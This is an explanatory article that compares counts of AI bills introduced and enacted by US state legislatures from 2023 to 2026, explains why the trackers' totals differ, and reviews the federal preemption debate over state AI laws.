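# How many AI bills US states introduce and enact

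## Who counts state AI bills, and the totals for each year

*The 2026 AI & Tech Policy Review* (Niparko, 2026) reports that US state legislators introduced 1,539 bills on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2026 and enacted 280. It credits these figures to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the association that serves all fifty state legislatures. The figures are therefore second-hand, and the review is a blog post published on 25 November, five weeks before the year ended. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for paying clients, had already listed 1,561 bills by 20 March, according to a copy of its page on the reference site Longterm Wiki. In 2023 the counts were below 200.

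Each state legislature publishes its own bills, and organisations compile national totals by searching those records and keeping a running list, or tracker. Each organisation has its own rule for what counts as an AI bill. People who want federal law to override state AI laws cite the totals as a reason, and MultiState (2025) noted that its own count was used this way.

### From filing to signature

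A state bill counts as introduced once a legislator files it in one chamber. The chamber's leaders send it to a committee, where most bills stop without a vote of the full chamber. To reach the governor, a bill must pass both chambers in the same wording (Nebraska has only one chamber). The governor can sign it, veto it or, in most states, let it become law unsigned. Legislators can override a veto, usually with more than a simple majority.

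BSA's *2024 State Summary on AI* (2024) counts 693 AI bills in 2024, of which 113 became law and another 77 passed one chamber. Except for those vetoed, the remaining bills, roughly 500, never passed the chamber where they started. California legislators considered 96 AI bills in 2026 and passed fewer than half of them through both chambers, according to MultiState's *Weekly Updates* (2026).

A governor may sign a bill months after legislators pass it. New York legislators passed several AI bills in June 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of the year to act on them. California's governor had until 30 September. A count of enacted laws made in the summer therefore misses many, and even one made in late November is not final.

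Some of the "laws" in an NCSL figure may be resolutions, because NCSL sometimes counts bills and resolutions together. The maps in its *State Legislative Update* (2024), for example, have a single category for "Enacted bills or adopted resolutions". Legislators use resolutions to state an opinion or arrange their own business, such as a study committee, and most resolutions bind nobody outside the legislature. In 2025 New Jersey legislators adopted one that urged generative AI companies to make voluntary commitments on whistleblower protection, according to the Cato Institute.

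### When the legislatures meet

Most states run two-year sessions that begin in an odd-numbered year. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, the public page of the firm's tracker, lists 44 states as being in the second year of a session in 2026. In 23 of them, unfinished bills from 2025 carry over. In the other 21, unfinished bills expired at the end of 2025, and sponsors who still want them have to file them again. The same proposal can therefore produce one bill in a carry-over state and two in a state without carry-over.

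New Jersey and Virginia start their two-year sessions in even-numbered years, most recently in 2026. Because Virginia's previous session covered both 2024 and 2025, MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) includes two Virginia bills that became law in 2024.

Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, so comparing an even year with an odd one means comparing 46 legislatures with 50. Leaving out Texas matters because it is a large state. Texas legislators had filed more than 30 AI bills by 20 November 2026, but those bills are for the session that opens on 12 January 2027.

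### Four organisations that count

MultiState, a state government relations firm, tracks hundreds of thousands of bills for hundreds of clients. It builds its AI list from what those clients want to follow, so the list is broad. The list covers both introduced bills and enacted laws, and MultiState's page is the best single source for recent years because it gives exact numbers for more than one year.

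NCSL works for the state legislatures. Its staff research policy for legislators of both parties and keep a database of AI bills that covers Washington, DC, and the territories as well as the states. The public usually gets its totals as round numbers, from staff talks and other people's articles. PYMNTS (2025), a business news site, reported a talk in which Chelsea Canada of NCSL put the year's AI bills at roughly 1,000, with about 100 enacted. The Cato Institute, also citing Canada, reports over 1,000 bills, more than twice the number in 2024, and about 100 measures that 38 states "adopted or enacted". That wording again suggests that the total includes resolutions.

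The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts only enacted state laws, not introduced bills. Its series is the longest, going back to 2016. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) lists one state law for 2016, 49 for 2023 and 131 for 2024. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 150 for 2025.

BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade group for makers of business software, lobbies state legislators for a consistent approach across states, so it has a stake in how people see the volume of bills. Its 2024 count of 693 bills is still close to MultiState's 635, and both counts include bills from 45 states.

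All of these totals change during the year and for some time afterward. On 21 November 2025, with seven legislatures still in session, MultiState listed 1,136 introduced bills and 136 enacted laws for 2025. Its year-end review, *2025 State of State AI Policy*, lists 1,208 and 144, and its tracker page now lists 145 enacted laws. For 2024, the review lists 634 introduced bills and the tracker page 635. Differences of one don't matter, but the 2025 count of introduced bills rose by 72 in the last weeks of the year, so two accurate citations of the same tracker can disagree.

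The totals for 2026 are less settled. On the same day in March, MultiState's list had 1,561 bills in 45 states, and Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) put NCSL's at over 800 in 44 states and Washington, DC. Later in the legislative season, *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, reported "more than 1,500" bills in 45 states. Because the number of states matches, this may be MultiState's total rounded, so it is weak independent confirmation. MultiState has not yet published its full total for 2026, and it published the one for 2025 only as it prepared for the 2026 sessions.

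| Tracker | Year | Introduced | Enacted | Date of the count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BSA | 2023 | 191 | no figure | 22 October 2024 |
| BSA | 2024 | 693 | 113 | 22 October 2024 |
| MultiState | 2023 | under 200 | no figure | in retrospect |
| MultiState | 2024 | 635 | 99 | in retrospect |
| MultiState | 2025 | 1,136 | 136 | 21 November 2025 |
| MultiState | 2025 | 1,208 | 144 (later 145) | year-end review |
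| MultiState, via Longterm Wiki | 2026 | 1,561 | no figure | 20 March 2026 |
| NCSL | 2024 | over 400 | no figure | undated |
| NCSL, via Cato Institute | 2025 | over 1,000 | about 100 | during 2025 |
| NCSL, via Free State Foundation | 2026 | over 800 | no figure | 20 March 2026 |
| NCSL, via Niparko | 2026 | 1,539 | 280 | 25 November 2026 |
| Stanford HAI | 2016 | not counted | 1 | 2025 edition |
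| Stanford HAI | 2020 | not counted | fewer than 10 | 2026 edition |
| Stanford HAI | 2023 | not counted | 49 | 2025 edition |
| Stanford HAI | 2024 | not counted | 131 | 2025 edition |
| Stanford HAI | 2025 | not counted | 150 | 2026 edition |

The AI Index rows come from two editions, but Stanford's researchers barely changed the older state totals between them. The state totals in the 2025 edition add up to 265 laws for 2016 to 2024. Those in the 2026 edition add up to 416 for 2016 to 2025, or 266 without the 150 laws of 2025, a net increase of one. The federal count fell from 27 laws through 2024 in the 2025 edition to 25 through 2025 in the 2026 edition, after a change of method for national laws. The same sums give 84 state laws for 2017 to 2022, fewer than legislators passed in 2024 alone.

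### Where "190, 700, over 1,000" comes from

Commonly repeated totals for state AI bills are about 190 in 2023, 700 in 2024 and over 1,000 in 2025. The first two are rounded from BSA's counts of 191 and 693. BSA published those counts in October 2024, so the 2025 figure must come from another source. It is consistent with both NCSL's round figure and MultiState's count of 1,208.

The joined series correctly shows an increase but understates it. It rises by 44 per cent, from 693 to 1,000, while MultiState's own count rose by 90 per cent between the same two years and NCSL's more than doubled. Anyone who relies on this popular version will think that growth slowed in 2025 much more than it did.

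Combining the counts in other ways would be more misleading. If NCSL's 2024 figure were followed by MultiState's 1,208 for 2025, the number of bills would appear to triple in a year. If MultiState's 2025 figure were followed by NCSL's 800 from March 2026, the number would appear to fall by a third, in a year when both organisations recorded an increase. *Halfway Through 2026* (2026), from the technology industry blog Project DISCO, gives a figure of "well over 2,000" for 2026, but that covers technology bills of every kind, so it doesn't belong in an AI series.

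### Growth within each tracker

MultiState's count of introduced bills at least tripled from 2023 to 2024, which is consistent with BSA's count, which grew 3.6 times. MultiState's count rose by 90 per cent in 2025 and by another 29 per cent by 20 March 2026, when many legislatures were still in session. If MultiState's 2026 list includes bills carried over from 2025, part of the 2026 increase comes from counting those bills again.

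The legislative calendar, by contrast, lowers the 2026 total, because Texas and three other states have no regular session that year. MultiState found AI bills in 45 states in 2024, all 50 in 2025 and 45 by March 2026. States with at least one bill averaged about 14 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 35 so far in 2026. That average rose 44 per cent from 2025 to 2026, while the raw total rose 29 per cent.

NCSL's figures allow only rough growth rates. Introduced bills more than doubled from 2024 to 2025, then grew by roughly half to 1,539. A narrower NCSL count, of bills aimed at the private sector, rose nearly sevenfold from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025, according to *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). Both are odd years, so differences between odd-year and even-year legislative calendars don't distort that comparison.

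NCSL's enacted total appears to have nearly tripled in a year, from about 100 to 280. This is the least reliable of the growth figures, because the 100 is an official's round number, the 280 comes from a blog, and either may include resolutions. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) published a New York University count of more than 100 AI laws in 29 states by 1 July 2026. Governors, including California's, signed more after that date, so the final total should be well above 100. It is doubtful that these later laws account for the whole difference from 280, and NCSL probably also uses a wider definition.

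The number of AI laws enacted grew more slowly in 2025 than the number of bills introduced. MultiState counted 145 enacted laws, up 46 per cent from 99 in 2024, which was about half the growth rate for introductions. The AI Index counted 150, up 15 per cent from 131, after the number had grown more than two-and-a-half-fold in 2024.

Even that 15 per cent rise came entirely from four states whose legislatures had no regular session in 2024. Subtracting the state totals in the 2025 edition from those in the 2026 edition gives each state's laws for 2025. Texas had 12, North Dakota 9, Montana 8 and Nevada 2, for a total of 31. The other 46 states enacted about 119, down from 131. California went from 22 to 20 and Utah from 12 to 7, while Maryland rose from 8 to 11. The single law that Stanford's researchers added to the earlier years is too few to change this result, though larger corrections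 that cancelled each other out could make the figure for a particular state less accurate.

The fairest comparisons are therefore between years when the same legislatures met. All 50 met in 2023 and 2025, and between those years the AI Index total tripled, from 49 laws to 150, while MultiState's count of introduced bills grew more than sixfold. The same four legislatures did not meet in 2024 and 2026, and by 20 March 2026 MultiState's count for the year had reached about two and a half times its 2024 count.

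## What each side in the preemption debate takes the numbers to show

Supporters of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject, want a single national rule for AI. They cite the number of state bills as evidence that companies will face fifty different sets of requirements. Opponents use figures from the same trackers to argue that most bills fail and that few of those enacted regulate AI companies.

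### How preemption works

The US Constitution makes federal law "the supreme law of the land", so a state can no longer enforce a law that Congress has validly overridden. Congress can include a clause in a statute that describes which state laws it overrides. Even without such a clause, courts can find that a federal statute overrides a state law because the two conflict.

How much state law survives depends on the wording of the federal law. A federal ceiling bars states from requiring more than the federal rule does, while a floor lets stricter state laws stand. A moratorium bans state laws for a set number of years, and Congress can pass one without replacing those laws with a federal rule.

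A president has much less power here. An executive order can direct federal agencies to act within limits Congress has set, for example by suing a state or attaching conditions to grants, but it cannot repeal a state law. The law stays in force until a court blocks it or the state's legislators change it.

### Two failed attempts in Congress

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Donald Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with an exception for laws that made AI easier to adopt. Its supporters cut the term to five years as a compromise, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

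The consumer group Public Citizen estimated that the moratorium would have blocked at least 200 state laws, from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving vehicles, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Supporters of preemption treat a large number of state laws as a measure of the burden on companies, while opponents treat it as a measure of the protection people would lose.

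Later that year, supporters tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as one it must pass. On 2 December 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, blamed both defeats on the lack of a meaningful federal standard to replace the state rules. Members of Congress raised a similar objection, and also cited states' rights, in the Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*.

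### The executive order, the framework and the draft bill

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to contest state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, the federal programme that pays for broadband networks. These funds are for purposes other than building the networks.

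The order also told White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the proposed law and do not stop the task force from suing over state laws on those subjects.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published its framework, which recommended that Congress adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework has no legal force of its own.

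Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, then released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on 4 June. The draft would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. It would preserve laws of general application and state rules on how companies sell and use AI systems. Unlike the moratorium, the draft would impose federal duties on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They would have to report serious safety incidents, and the larger developers would also have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors.

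The Future of Privacy Forum expected the draft to have the greatest effect on three state laws about frontier models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported instead that the draft would not override those laws. The Forum's reading is more convincing because all three laws place duties on model developers, and Trahan's office later named them as targets of a successor bill. Other laws are harder to classify. For example, a chatbot law that requires a company to change how it trains a model regulates both development and use.

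On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. Broadband Breakfast reports that in the statement, the FTC takes the view that federal regulation implicitly overrides a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed that law by then.

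### Where preemption stood in early December 2026

Congress has not passed a law that preempts state AI laws in general. Obernolte and Trahan moved the frontier-model part of their draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and introduced it on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

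In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would override state AI laws. It would also give developers of the most advanced models a legal duty to design against catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of unsafe models. The senators had published no text by mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 expires.

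No court has yet ruled in these lawsuits that federal law preempts a state AI law. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department both challenged Colorado's AI Act in court. The act set duties for developers and users of high-risk systems. According to Engine, a court order paused enforcement. On 14 May, before any court had ruled on the suits, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers.

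In August the Justice Department backed another xAI suit, this one against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's view. In California, a federal court refused a major developer's request to block a law requiring companies to publish information about their training data, according to Engine.

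The FTC's statement is still a proposal, and the order's condition on broadband money is still in place. Broadband Breakfast's 29 November review of the federal measures named no state that had lost money under the condition.

The midterm elections on 3 November changed the prospects more than any of these measures. Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats won both the House and the Senate. They take control in January. Rijo (2026) concluded in *Democrats win Congress* that the result upends Republican plans to preempt state AI laws. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) wrote that strong federal AI legislation is now much more likely.

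Trump can still veto any bill, as Revell (2026) noted in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. A broad moratorium would need Democratic votes, and a Democratic bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In June, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that preemption would take a bipartisan compromise, and the election strengthens his argument.

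### The case for one national rule

Trump argues that companies cannot operate if every state has a say. In a December 2025 post quoted by StateScoop, a news site on technology in state government, he wrote that a company can't be expected to get "50 Approvals every time they want to do something". This overstates what the best-known state laws do. The three frontier-model laws require safety plans, transparency reports and incident reports, and Illinois adds audits.

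*Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026) reports that in March 2026 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, described fifty states "going in fifty different directions" and cited 1,200 AI bills introduced that year. It is unclear which tracker the number came from. It is well below MultiState's count for that month and well above NCSL's. It is close to MultiState's year-end count of 1,208 for 2025, so Sacks may have presented the previous year's total as the current one. Or he may have used a MultiState figure from a few weeks earlier, when the 2026 list was shorter.

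Engine cites a total of more than 1,500 bills, which is probably MultiState's figure rounded, but it makes a better argument with chatbot bills. It counted close to 100 of them in 34 states in 2026, of which at least a dozen became law, and wrote that "the volume matters less than the requirements and prohibitions in the bills".

The chatbot laws Engine describes do differ a great deal. Oregon lets individuals sue. Washington requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and to respond when a user expresses thoughts of self-harm. Tennessee, by Engine's account, makes it a felony to knowingly train an AI system to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support. A startup with users in all three states must comply with all three laws or stop serving at least one of the states.

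Engine argues that small companies suffer most, because lawsuits by individuals raise their costs and expose them to bad-faith claims, and because rules written for the largest developers also affect startups that build on those developers' models. It also says startups have neither the ability nor the money to comply with a California proposal that would make developers keep databases of all the copyrighted material in their training data. These effects are plausible, but Engine doesn't estimate what a typical startup spends on compliance.

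The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology firms, makes a similar case without a bill count. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, says that companies face definitions, obligations and enforcement standards that vary by state, which can raise costs and make new products harder to develop. In 2025, CCIA estimated that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035, according to S&P Global (2025). That pause is far broader than the Obernolte-Trahan proposals, so the estimate can't be used to support them.

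### The case against overriding the states

In a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, Jared Hayden answers Sacks with MultiState's count from November 2025. Of 1,136 bills, 136 became law, and only 26 of those directly regulated AI companies. Hayden also reviewed 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33, from 12 states, contained rules specific to developers or to deployers (organisations that use AI systems). He concludes that the states are moving towards a consensus and that this "hardly constitutes" a dangerous patchwork of 1,200 laws.

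Sacks, however, had cited 1,200 bills, not laws. Hayden's own numbers also partly support the other side. If the memo and MultiState applied roughly the same test, most of the 33 laws date from 2025 alone, so the laws that matter most to companies are few but increasing quickly.

States that share a concern can still write different rules, which further weakens the claim of consensus. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. These differences do burden developers, but much less than "fifty different directions" suggests, because a developer can meet all three deadlines by reporting within 72 hours.

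The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, objects to preemption mainly on legal grounds. Its executive director, Alan Butler, wrote after the December order that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, and EPIC told the FTC in July that it has no power to preempt them either. EPIC also objects to the White House framework that would replace state law, calling it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", as Broadband Breakfast reports.

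Many opponents of preemption want Congress to act, but they object to it removing state protections before it has passed its own. So far Congress has passed only narrow laws, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours. State lawmakers told Bloomberg Government in July 2025 that they remained on guard against another attempt at preemption. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to set up a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

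Some of these critics were dissatisfied even with the June draft, which did include federal duties. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner.

### A federal rule for frontier models only

Some people between these positions want a federal standard for the most powerful models but would leave most other state law alone. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it preempted too much. In the memo, Hayden comes close to this view, accepting preemption as a normal part of American government but objecting to the broad preemption that technology lobbyists have sought.

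The FRONTIER Act is much narrower than the June draft. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the heaviest duties on the companies that spend the most. Section 9 would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, protections for minors, rules for organisations and people that use AI, and control over their own purchases. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as examples of what the clause is meant to cover.

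The total number of state bills is almost irrelevant to a proposal like this, which would displace a handful of laws and leave the chatbot laws that worry Engine largely in place. It would give very little relief to a company that wants relief from 1,500 bills.

Trahan has since moved further towards the states. On 19 November Trahan's office called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal bill would stand, according to Broadband Breakfast. If the June draft had worked this way, New York and Illinois could have kept their 72-hour deadline alongside the draft's 15 days. A floor would preserve stricter protections, but also some of the differences that companies complain about. Someone, probably a court, would also have to decide which of two rules is more protective when each is stricter in a different way.

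### The facts in dispute

The preemption debate is partly about who should govern a national industry, which no count of bills can settle. It also involves two factual questions, which are how many bills and laws there are and what the laws require. Bills and laws need separate counts because a bill that dies imposes no duties, although companies do pay firms like MultiState to track it. The content of the laws matters because a chatbot company would have good reason to complain about 280 new state laws if most of them regulated how it builds its product, but little reason if most of them funded university courses or governed how state agencies use AI.

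## Why the counts differ, and what share of bills become law

For 2025, published counts of state AI bills range from 210 to 1,208, and counts of enacted laws from 20 to 159. The lowest figures come from organisations that count only certain kinds of AI bills. Trackers that try to count all of them differ much less when their totals are from the same time of year.

### The 2025 counts side by side

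*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a report from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), counts 210 bills in 42 states that could directly or indirectly affect companies that develop or use AI. It lists 20 of these as enacted, but governors had signed only 11 when the report came out in October 2025. The other nine, eight of them from California, had passed both chambers and were waiting for a governor's decision.

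The Council of State Governments, an association of state officials, counted 252 AI measures, according to Government Technology (2025). The Transparency Coalition (2025), a Seattle non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, counted nearly 600 bills and, by late October, 73 laws. The coalition doesn't explain in its announcement which bills it leaves out, so it is unclear why its total is half of MultiState's.

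In *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025), New York University's Center on Technology Policy counts 159 AI laws for the year. It counts data centre laws separately, and Tech Policy Press gives the center's figure for those as 37.

NCSL's total depends on when someone read it. Gluck and colleagues put it at 1,033 bills in the supplement to their report. In March 2026, an NCSL policy associate told Arizona legislators that the 2025 total was "over 1,200", according to Citizen Portal's *NCSL policy associate briefs Arizona committee on surge of state AI laws* (2026), a machine-written summary of the hearing.

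| Tracker | Bills, 2025 | Laws, 2025 | Date of the count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FPF (Gluck and colleagues) | 210 | 20, of which 11 signed | October 2025 |
| Council of State Governments, via Government Technology | 252 measures | no figure | during 2025 |
| Transparency Coalition | nearly 600 | 73 | late October 2025 |
| NCSL, earlier count | 1,033 | about 100 | during 2025 |
| NCSL, via Citizen Portal | over 1,200 | no figure | March 2026 |
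| MultiState | 1,208 | 144 | year-end review |
| Stanford HAI | not counted | 150 | 2026 edition |
| New York University (Brennen and colleagues) | no figure | 159, plus 37 on data centres | end of 2025 |

The three broad year-end counts of laws (144, 150 and 159) are within about 10 per cent of each other, and NCSL's later count of bills is almost the same as MultiState's. These similar totals suggest that about 1,200 bills and 150 laws is a fair description of 2025 under a broad definition of AI legislation, although the lists may not contain the same bills.

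### What each tracker includes

The counts differ mainly because the trackers have different rules about which subjects to include. MultiState includes bills on self-driving vehicles, facial recognition, study committees and budget items that encourage AI investment. FPF leaves out bills that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal law, and bills on subjects such as elections, housing and public education. MultiState therefore counts a law that makes it a crime to share sexual deepfakes, but FPF does not. This probably explains much of the gap between their totals for laws, because 67 of the 144 laws MultiState counts concern deepfakes.

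People can also sort the same list differently. Gluck and colleagues found that 295 of NCSL's 1,033 bills would place obligations on industry and 685 would not, which leaves 53 unexplained. According to IAPP, NCSL classed 589 of its 2025 bills as focused on the private sector, about twice the 295. A bill can concern private companies without requiring anything of them, for example by letting them test products under relaxed rules. NCSL's figure may also come from a later, longer list.

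Counts differ partly in which resolutions they include. The Council of State Governments' "measures" include a Louisiana House resolution on AI training in state education agencies, which a count of bills would omit. But excluding every resolution would omit some with practical effects, such as the joint resolution Delaware used to set up a testing programme for AI agents. Joint resolutions can have the force of law in some states. Quorum's *2025 State Legislative Trends Report* (2025), which covers state bills on all subjects, excludes only simple and concurrent resolutions, which normally don't go to a governor.

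Counting territories makes less difference. NCSL includes them, while MultiState describes its totals as bills from the 50 states. In August 2025, MultiState separately reported that three Puerto Rican AI bills had passed their first chamber. Numbers that small would hardly change a total above 1,000.

Companion bills affect the counts more, especially in New York, where legislators often file the same proposal in both chambers. The RAISE Act, for example, was both Assembly Bill 6453 and Senate Bill 6953. MultiState merges New York's companions in its list of enacted laws but not in its list of introduced bills, so the RAISE Act counts once as enacted and twice as introduced.

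Including data centre laws could raise a total by a fifth or more. New York University counted 159 AI laws and 37 data centre laws, which would make 196 together. Brennen and colleagues report that most of the 2025 data centre laws extended tax breaks, so someone measuring the burden of AI regulation has good reason to leave them out. MultiState doesn't mention data centres in its method note, but its category of budget incentives for AI investment could cover some of these laws.

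### How totals grow after the sessions end

*Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (MultiState, 2025) reports 1,080 bills for 2025 as of August. MultiState's total was 1,136 on 21 November and 1,208 in its year-end review, a rise of 12 per cent since August, when most legislatures had already finished for the year. Some of the additional bills must have come from the few states still in session. MultiState's staff may also have found bills they had missed, or added bills that legislators had amended to mention AI.

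MultiState's staff also revise their lists of laws. They counted 68 deepfake laws in August, 65 in November and 67 at the end of the year. States are unlikely to have repealed three new deepfake laws within months, so the staff probably merged or reclassified some entries.

The date of the count matters even more for enacted laws. New York University counted 121 AI laws by 1 July 2025 and 159 by the end of the year, so almost a quarter of the year's laws came in the second half.

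NCSL's figure of about 100 laws for 2025 may not cover the whole year. NCSL attributed those laws to 38 states, but by March 2026 its policy associate was saying that roughly 45 states had adopted or enacted AI measures. New York University's count rose similarly, from 39 states on 1 July 2025 to 46 at the end of the year. The similarity suggests that NCSL's figure dates from the middle of 2025 and that its final total was higher. If that total grew at the same pace as New York University's, it ended near 130.

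### The gap in March 2026

On 20 March 2026, MultiState listed 1,561 AI bills for the year and NCSL listed just over 800. Different rules about what counts as an AI bill are unlikely to explain a gap this large, since both organisations' totals for 2025 ended at about 1,200.

Carry-over bills might explain the gap. At the end of 2025, about 1,060 of the bills on MultiState's list had not become law, and 23 states let unfinished bills continue into 2026. If those states accounted for half of the unfinished bills, which is only an assumption, carry-over would add about 530 bills to the 2026 list, or some 70 per cent of the gap. MultiState doesn't say whether its 2026 total includes carried-over bills. IAPP counted new bills separately, reporting that legislators had introduced at least 240 AI bills by 1 February, in addition to "many bills held over from 2025".

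The growth in NCSL's totals is better evidence that its list was behind. An NCSL official told Alaska legislators on 14 April that states had introduced 1,100 AI bills in 2026, according to Citizen Portal's *NCSL expert says states are racing to regulate AI* (2026), another machine-written summary. That is up to 300 more than on 20 March, when sessions were already beginning to wind down, according to the Free State Foundation. NCSL's total had passed 1,300 by late July, according to Project DISCO, and Niparko put it at 1,539 in November. Legislators file most bills early in a session, so NCSL's staff were probably still adding bills from the winter.

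NCSL's November total is also within 22 bills of MultiState's March total. If MultiState had included hundreds of carried-over bills and NCSL none, NCSL's count should have stayed well below MultiState's. So delay probably explains more of the gap than carry-over does, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

### What share of AI bills become law

The enactment rate is the number of enacted laws divided by the number of introduced bills, for one tracker and one period. By MultiState's count, the rate fell from 15.6 per cent in 2024 to 11.9 per cent in 2025.

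| Tracker | Year | Laws and bills | Rate | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BSA | 2024 | 113 of 693 | 16.3% | dates from October |
| MultiState | 2024 | 99 of 635 | 15.6% | may count companion bills twice |
| MultiState | 2025 | 144 of 1,208 | 11.9% | counts New York companion bills twice |
| Transparency Coalition | 2025 | 73 of nearly 600 | about 12% | unclear subject rule |
| NCSL | 2025 | about 100 of about 1,000 | about 10% | number of laws probably from mid-year |
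| FPF (Gluck and colleagues) | 2025 | 20 of 210 | 9.5% | omits laws on government use only |
| NCSL, via Niparko | 2026 | 280 of 1,539 | 18.2% | no second source for the 280 |

In November 2025 MultiState wrongly gave the share of bills enacted as "10%", when it had counted 136 laws out of 1,136 bills, which is 12 per cent. Anyone who compared the 10 per cent figure with the year-end numbers would wrongly conclude that the rate had risen in the last weeks of the year.

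NCSL's 18 per cent for 2026 would be a sharp rise from about 10 per cent, but New York University's counts give reason to doubt it. The university counted 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026. If the rest of the year followed the pattern of 2025, it would count about 143 for 2026, roughly half of NCSL's 280. Yet in mid-2025 NCSL had apparently counted fewer laws than the university, about 100 against 121. Resolutions could explain NCSL's higher figure for 2026, but only if its 2025 figure left them out or states adopted far more of them this year. Until NCSL's own figures confirm the 18 per cent, it is weak evidence that states have become readier to pass AI bills.

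### What distorts the rate

Duplicate bills lower the enactment rate. New York enacted the RAISE Act, but MultiState lists it as two bills, only one of them enacted. If a tenth of MultiState's 1,208 bills were duplicates, removing them would raise the 2025 rate from 11.9 to 13.2 per cent.

Pending bills can distort the enactment rate in either direction. A tracker that counts them as failures understates the rate, but FPF counted nine unsigned bills as enacted, eight from California and one from New York, and some of them probably failed. MultiState's November list of laws with duties for AI developers and deployers omits three of the eight California bills: SB 7 on automated decisions about workers, SB 11 on digital replicas and AB 1064 on children's use of chatbots. At least SB 7 and AB 1064 would seem to belong on that list if they had become law. New York's governor signed the ninth bill,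 the RAISE Act. Without the three California bills, FPF's total would be 17 laws and its rate 8 per cent.

A larger problem, however, makes FPF's rate too low. The 210 bills include some on how government agencies use AI, but the 20 laws leave out those that deal only with government use. According to the supplement, 76 per cent of the bills, or about 160, would place obligations on industry. Dividing the 20 laws by those 160 bills gives 12.5 per cent.

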